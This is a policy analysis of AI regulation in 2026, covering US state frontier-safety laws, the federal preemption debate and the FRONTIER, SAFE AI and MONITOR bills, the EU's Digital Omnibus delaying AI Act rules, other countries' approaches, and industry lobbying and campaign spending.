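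First, a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing documents that cover each required topic in little detail. Bullock cites xAI, whose framework gives only a cursory description of its safety practices, although Musk often warns that AI could end humanity. California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules, but it may struggle to supervise software companies on the other side of the country.

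The other weakness is in the Illinois audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards, but it doesn't explicitly let a state agency write more detailed rules. Accounting has had the same problem for decades, and containing it took detailed rules and a regulator. The audit market may also have formed by the time the Illinois requirement starts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before the first Illinois audits.

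Virginia has taken a smaller step with a new law that only calls for officials to study whether an independent verification system would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Preemption in exchange for audits

In June 2026 two House members proposed a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ten-year moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more oversight. For three years, their draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to regular checks by federally licensed outside auditors, called independent verification organizations. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI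 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft also set aside $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models, and gave it power to license auditors and set rules for their independence. Bullock thinks this was the best part. He argues that the federal government will have to respond if AI turns out to threaten national security, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few weeks. He also found a serious gap in the audit provisions. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but it might not be able to act if the developer ignored the auditor's recommendations.

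Most of the opposition was about preemption. A list from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) shows that the draft would have overridden AB 2013 (the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court) and part of a California law on watermarks for AI-generated content. Trahan's office also said that the frontier safety laws would be "federalized", which appears to mean preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not affect those safety laws, but the sponsor's own account is better evidence.

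No existing preemption statute uses the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no precedent for how broadly courts would read it. Bullock expected them to apply it to more than the three frontier laws. He concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but he would have accepted a version in which federal audits, disclosure and incident reports replaced only their state equivalents.

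The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, came close to that trade. It would keep states from imposing new obligations on outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, backed the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the preemption, which now had no expiry date, and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

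The July bill would have given Washington far more power than any state has. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- **Coverage.** A developer counts as large if it has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A well-funded startup with few customers would therefore face duties that the state laws reserve for bigger sellers.
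- **Audits.** Large developers undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also give a licensed verification organization access to their records at any time.
- **Incidents.** Developers must report theft of a model's weights and loss of control. Unlike in California, a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.
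- **Emergency orders.** The Commerce Secretary may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations.

Federal officials could also have restricted a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. The company could have demanded a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then gone to court. Anthropic had no such procedure when the Commerce Department used export controls against its models in June.

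The strongest argument for the July bill is that it would have replaced three modest state laws with a regulator that could stop a dangerous model. The bill's weakness is that it would depend on one department's willingness to act. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If a secretary never used the emergency power and wrote lax rules for auditors, the states could not impose their own audits. They would keep only a supporting role, in which state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties.

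### Ceilings and floors

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, complained that the June draft turned a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, into a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more than the federal rule does.

Suppose New York's and California's laws are in force and a large developer loses control of a model, which injures someone. The developer establishes this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. The danger is over by then, so California's 24-hour rule does not apply. New York requires a report within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, while California allows 15 days, until March 16. Congress could add a federal deadline of either 72 hours or 15 days.

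| Federal deadline | As a ceiling | As a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | The report is due on March 16. New York's shorter deadline disappears. | New York still gets its report by March 4. Everyone else can wait until March 16. |
| 72 hours | The report is due on March 4. No state may ask for it sooner. | The report is due on March 4. A state may ask for it sooner. |

A federal deadline of 72 hours would speed up reporting in California whether or not states could set stricter deadlines. Letting states be stricter matters most when the federal rule is weaker than the strictest state rule, or when a state later finds a reason to tighten its own. If federal law barred states from setting deadlines shorter than 15 days, New York officials could lose 12 days in which to warn a hospital or a power company about a fault.

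The example also shows why, under a floor, one strict state can affect the whole country. Once a developer has written its report for New York, it can send copies to California and Washington with almost no extra work. Companies that dislike this effect have a reason to prefer a ceiling, though they may also just want to deal with one regulator.

Supporters of a federal minimum standard organized over the summer. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to add to them (ARI, 2026).

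### The bills of November and December

The bills in Congress have since moved toward a floor. On November 19, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. The same day, her fellow Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4, the outline had become a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act.

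All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. Schiff's goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before each release. Trahan's is the least prescriptive. None would preempt stronger state laws.

Trahan thus withdrew in November the concession on preemption she had made in July. The summer's security incidents and the pressure from groups like ARI probably played a part, but so did the midterm elections two weeks earlier. In July a Democrat needed Republican leaders to bring any bill to a vote, and those leaders wanted preemption most. From January Republicans will no longer control the schedule.

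### What the midterms change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The new Congress takes over on January 3, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce all three federal bills.

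Democratic leaders will be able to keep a moratorium from reaching a vote, so Congress is very unlikely to preempt state AI laws before 2029 without passing a strong federal law in return. They will also be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees, none of which requires the president's signature. A committee could, for example, subpoena the testing framework that the White House has kept private, or ask the Commerce Department to explain how it decides who may use a new model.

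Passing a new federal law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but only a simple majority in the House. The morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills.

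Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's early numbers, at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. A few Republicans have put their names to AI safety bills, but far fewer than an override would need.

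A veto could therefore stop any of the new requirements in the three bills, including the federal floor. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been skeptical of strict duties for companies. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as a reason for Congress to write a light-touch law that Trump might sign. Democrats may not want that bargain if it includes preemption, because the state laws will stay in force without a deal.

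Trump might also sign a stronger bill than Londono would like. Hashim and colleagues point out that Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalize what the administration already does, and the president has changed his position on AI testing before. Democrats could attach a bill to the annual defense act, as Scalise tried to do with preemption, so that a veto would also hold up military funding. Trump vetoed a defense act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

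## What did Europe postpone, and what have other governments done?

While Congress argued over a first federal AI law, the European Union amended its existing AI Act. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems and relaxed some of them. It left the rules on frontier models almost unchanged and gave the European Commission more power over some AI products.

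### From proposal to law

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on November 19, 2025, as part of a wider program to make Europe more competitive and reduce regulatory burdens. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical standards they needed, or on a final date if those standards never came. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards aren't ready.

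Negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They had little time, because most of the high-risk rules were due to start on August 2. Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on July 8. The European Union published it in the Official Journal on July 24 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). (Parliament's research service dates the adoption to May 29, but the Official Journal is the authoritative record.) The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

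| Rule | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

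The delay will have some permanent effects. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that went on sale before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Selling a single unit before then exempts later units of the same type. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk rules, while a rival that launches in January 2028 has to meet all of them. The AI Act already contained this exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it with systems for listed uses. The exemption probably matters less for software that changes often, since a new underlying model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

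### Lighter duties

The amendment also reduces some companies' obligations. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to support their staff's learning and need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Small firms already had some relief on paperwork and fines, and much of it now extends to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees.

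Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety part in regulated products. It now excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that only cuts an elevator's electricity use would probably not count.

The AI Act's main high-risk rules will no longer cover machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. It also has until August 2027 to identify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that it can lift the matching duties in the AI Act.

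A company whose product falls within a listed area may decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must then record the product in a public EU database, which lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarizes a joint analysis by nine civil society groups. Lawmakers rejected the idea, and the final law keeps the registration but asks for less information.

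### What stayed, and what became stricter

Europe did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines under them in August 2026 as planned. Europe also left the computing threshold for the strictest duties unchanged, although an industry group told Euronews (2025) that it was outdated. Frontier developers therefore gained little from the delay as model makers, though some also sell products that the high-risk rules will cover.

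The main transparency duties started on August 2, 2026 as planned. The law firm Stephenson Harwood warned its clients in *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) not to overlook them amid the news of postponement. Brinsa's *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) reports that the AI Board, which brings together the national governments, met the following month to discuss enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents.

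Oversight became stricter for some of the most widely used AI products. The Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, for example, it generally deals with one office in Brussels instead of authorities in 27 countries. The office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also order the company to provide access to its AI system and explain how it works. A company that refuses can be penalized for each day it does so. How much the office uses these powers will depend on its staff. Lawmakers called for "adequate resources" but left the amount to the EU's budget process.

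The amendment also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It clearly covers "nudification" apps, and it can also cover a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A company with good filters does not break the law merely because a determined user once gets past them, but it has to correct misuse it learns about. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. Belgium made the ban on sexual deepfakes a condition of its support, according to its statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It also regretted the four-month delay in marking AI-generated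 content, which it thought left people exposed to deepfakes.

### Were the standards really missing?

In the regulation's preamble, lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the rules.

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose. A standard gives engineers specific methods for measuring and documenting that accuracy. A company that follows a "harmonized" standard is also presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the Official Journal.

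In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to produce these documents by April 2025. That month the two bodies said they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

The Commission renewed its request in June 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's work, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the bodies had already said they would need until 2026. They missed the new deadline too, for all but one standard. The 2025 presentation attributed delays to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts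 who had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that people leading work on several of the standards asked the bodies to restore the usual consensus process. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

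The standards bodies adopted the first standard on July 12, 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes its work to comply with the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month.

The official reason is therefore true but incomplete. Companies could not have relied on any harmonized standard on August 2, 2026. But standards are optional, so their absence made compliance more expensive and uncertain, not impossible. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. According to the preamble, these specifications and other guidance were late too, so the Commission bears some of the blame for the problem it cited.

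The rules on general-purpose models started without harmonized standards. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it pointed developers to a code of practice instead. It could have tried a similar stopgap for high-risk systems, but this would have been harder because those rules affect employers, schools, hospitals and many small software firms, whereas relatively few companies build general-purpose models and many of those have large legal teams.

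Late standards also cannot explain the whole amendment. They are a reason to postpone a rule, but not to shorten an entry in a public database or relax a duty to train staff. The Commission's campaign for competitiveness better explains those changes.

### Lost protection, or the same burden later?

Critics attack the amendment from two directions. AlgorithmWatch and its partners, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, object that companies and public bodies already use AI in hiring, policing, migration and health care. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will lack the protections that the AI Act promised for August 2026, such as human oversight and risk management. The applicant can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law. But discrimination is hard to prove without records of how the system worked, and the EU also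 postponed the duty to keep such records.

The groups also argue that the move on machinery could weaken workers' rights, because machinery law deals mainly with physical safety, while AI in a factory may also set the pace of work or monitor employees. This may be too pessimistic, since the Commission has to carry over the AI Act's main requirements. Their complaint about procedure is harder to answer. They say the Commission reopened the law without a proper impact assessment and before its most important safeguards had started, which gives companies a reason to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

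The law that passed gave most of its targeted concessions to smaller companies and machinery makers. The largest technology companies got a more powerful supervisor and no relief from the rules on their models. BEUC, a European consumer organization, told Euronews in November 2025 that the proposal could only be read as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", but that is a poor description of the final law.

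The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly delayed its requirements. The same standards are meant to cover health care, policing and education, but a standard that suits one field may be of little use in another. Too few organizations are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. A company confused by these overlapping laws in 2026 may be just as confused in 2027. Raposo adds that uncertainty favors companies with enough money and lawyers to cope with it, so complicated rules may not protect the public well either.

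Her argument is strong for the listed uses, where the duties hardly changed. It is weaker for products, because the amendment lets assessment bodies apply once for approval under several laws and gives the Commission a way to remove duplicate duties. But much of that relief depends on work the Commission has yet to do, and it told the Council that it was "deeply concerned" about its 2027 deadlines.

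Both criticisms can be right. If the standards arrive late again, people will have gone 16 months without protection and companies will still face much the same costs. The delay will be worthwhile only if the Commission and the standards bodies use the time to make the rules easier to follow.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom has never adopted rules for frontier models, so it has had none to loosen. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans, mentioned such legislation but didn't name a bill. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill and had not published a draft by the end of 2025. Existing regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own fields, and the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier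 models by agreement with the companies, which could stop cooperating without breaking any AI law.

Canada came closer. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines for the worst offences of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The bill expired in January 2025 because a political crisis ended Parliament's session and led Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to announce that he would resign. Critics had already attacked the bill for leaving too much to later regulations. The next government showed little hurry to replace it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June 2025 that he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Canada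 still has a voluntary code for generative AI from 2023, but it has never adopted the kind of oversight the bill proposed.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea tightened oversight while Europe was postponing it. Its AI Basic Act, passed by the National Assembly in December 2024, took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of the most powerful systems must also assess risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the government. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in California, though the Korean rules add further conditions.

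Enforcement is much weaker than the list of duties suggests. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would hardly notice a fine that small, whereas a violation in California can cost it $1 million. The Korean government can still investigate a company and order it to correct a violation, which may matter more than the fine.

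Japan's AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the research and use of AI, and does little to compel companies. It asks them to cooperate with government policy and directs officials to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. Officials can then offer guidance, but the law contains no fines for companies that ignore it. To force a company to change course, officials have to use other laws, such as those on privacy or copyright. The AI law is still a small step toward oversight, because it gives the government a clear mandate to find out what went wrong.

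China has gone furthest in controlling releases. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this works much like a license for public chatbots, which neither the US nor the EU requires. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. But the government softened the 2023 rules before finalizing them, and the national legislature left a general AI law out of its plans for 2025.

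These rules are a poor guide to how China would handle a dangerous frontier model. The assessments focus heavily on political content, and the 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model with advanced hacking abilities and use it in its own research without an assessment. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI, but it is not binding.

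## Who presses for lighter rules, and how?

Developers, chip makers, investors, trade associations and start-ups all press governments for lighter AI rules, and the US government presses other countries to loosen theirs. Their aims differ, and some of the companies also ask for more oversight.

### What each group wants

The large developers disagree with one another. When Trump was about to sign the order on voluntary testing in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated their support, but Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called him to object (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The previous summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. OpenAI's position is mixed, because its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to a campaign fund for light regulation.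 His donations are compatible with OpenAI's support for the order if the company would rather have one voluntary federal scheme than several compulsory state ones.

Export controls matter more to Nvidia than audits of AI models, because they determine whether it can sell its best chips in China. In 2025 it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defense bill.

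Venture capital firms own shares in many young companies, which can't spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in sales. Some investors also hope for government contracts. ABC News reported that at an event the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz organized in San Francisco in October 2026, a market researcher highlighted $13.5 billion in US defense spending on autonomous systems and AI. Start-up founders there expected the government's hands-off approach to increase profits for companies that build AI defense and security systems.

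Trade associations represent companies that disagree with each other, so they tend to ask for things most members can accept, such as more time or a predictable procedure. The US government wants American companies to face fewer rules abroad, and it can threaten tariffs to press for this.

### Registered lobbying

American lobbyists must report every quarter what they spend to influence Congress and federal agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology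 company.

The newer companies account for much of the growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent more, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but that was about the same as in earlier years.

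These totals are a poor measure of pressure for lighter rules. Anthropic, which supports stronger safeguards, spent more than OpenAI. Companies also lobby about data centers, government contracts and taxes, and the disclosure forms list the topics but not what a company asked for. Some of the campaign money in 2026 supports regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

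### Campaign funds

Since 2010, American companies and individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. AI donors followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. It built up a large reserve, then used it to reward allies in both parties and punish candidates who wanted strict rules, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

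The largest AI political fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with it. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though such a gift can free up other money for campaigning.

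AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reports, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The total leaves out state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs. The larger figure of $250 million in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) is mostly cryptocurrency money. The figure of more than $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) is what AI companies and wealthy individuals donated, not what the groups spent.

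The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The table lists the results of this and other races with AI money.

| Race | AI money | Result |
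|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost the general election |
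| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

(White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million.)

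Most Republicans whom either camp supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Republicans lost many seats that year, so it is hard to tell from the results whether AI money helped or hurt the candidates who received it. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, did make AI an issue, calling Graham "Data Center Darline".

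A high success rate would not prove much either. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing a sure winner can still buy goodwill. The AI groups also put little of their direct spending into close races in the autumn. Sledge compared federal election records with independent ratings of each race and found that, by late October, only 5% of that spending had gone to contested general elections.

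### An investor with the president's ear

Investors can also influence policy by advising the president. David Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he held stakes in hundreds of companies connected to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. Kahn writes that Sacks still attended official briefings on the May testing order after leaving the post, and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On the morning of the signing, Sacks called Trump and warned him that a later administration could easily make the voluntary scheme compulsory.

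One official said that Sacks had "derailed it", according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. This is fairly good evidence of his influence, since Trump called off the ceremony within hours and several accounts agree on the reason. But the key sources are anonymous, Musk and Zuckerberg were also lobbying, and another source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading. Trump signed a milder version 12 days later, so the effect was also limited. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the delay and the softer text as support for the view that technology executives hold "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. The later export controls on Anthropic suggest that this sway has limits.

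### Letters to Brussels

In Europe, companies made their most visible request in an open letter on July 3, 2025. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The group behind the letter, the EU AI Champions Initiative, was led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. A week earlier, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, had also called for a pause.

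A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The rules on general-purpose models, which mattered most to Mistral and the American developers, had started on time.

The letter may have helped, but the Commission was already considering a delay. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had said in June that she did not rule out postponing parts of the law if the technical standards were late. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause that month. It is unclear whether the Commission would have acted without pressure from the companies.

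### Trade pressure from Washington

The US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, Bloomberg reported. The Commission published the code in July anyway, and most of the leading American developers signed it.

Most US trade threats concerned other European laws, on online content and competition. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. On November 24 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that the United States could lower its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminum if Europe took a more balanced approach to its digital rules. In December the US trade representative named Mistral, SAP, Spotify and other European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States.

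The Commission published its proposal to delay the AI Act five days before Lutnick made his offer, so the offer cannot explain the proposal. The threats of the previous months could have contributed, but the final law did little for the largest American developers. A government giving in to American pressure would probably have chosen different concessions.

### How far can influence be shown?

Contact followed by a policy change is weak evidence of influence, because the official may have wanted the change already. For example, Trump promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order on AI, before companies donated to his inauguration. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance laws, argues that the AI industry's spending on Trump from late 2024 brought clear "returns" in policy. The donations did not give him the idea of repealing the order, though they may have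 bought access or encouraged him to keep his promise.

Interviews can reveal methods of influence that leave no public record. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments consider at all, and 13 described direct advocacy. The study helps identify which methods to look for, but it can't measure how often companies succeed because it relies on the judgment of a small group.

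Copied text is stronger evidence. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills written by interest groups. They found at least 10,000 bills from eight years that were almost entirely copied. Researchers could test AI bills the same way, although copying would not prove that a bill passed because of the group that wrote it.

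OpenAI privately asked for narrower AI rules in Europe not long before Altman publicly called for regulation. Its submissions to EU officials, which Time magazine obtained in 2023 through freedom of information requests, included a 2022 paper in which the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Lawmakers later dropped language that could have treated all general-purpose systems as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so the documents do not show which company, if any, caused the change.

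### Pressure from voters

Polls suggest that many voters want more oversight than the industry's campaign funds support. In a May 2026 survey of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security, Kahn reports. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its choice of questions may have raised these numbers. The letter from Steve Bannon and his allies that month is separate evidence that some conservatives feel strongly about the issue.

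Opposition to data centers is broader. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers also helped Democrats win Congress.

These votes against data centers make it riskier for politicians to be seen as the industry's friend, and they give companies that need land and power a reason to improve their reputation. The votes do not directly support audits or safety tests for frontier models. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and some may care little about what models can do.

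### Executives who wanted rules back

In June 2026 the government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI, and some executives who had supported Trump's deregulation changed their minds. Executives at frontier companies then told Politico that the government's case-by-case approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

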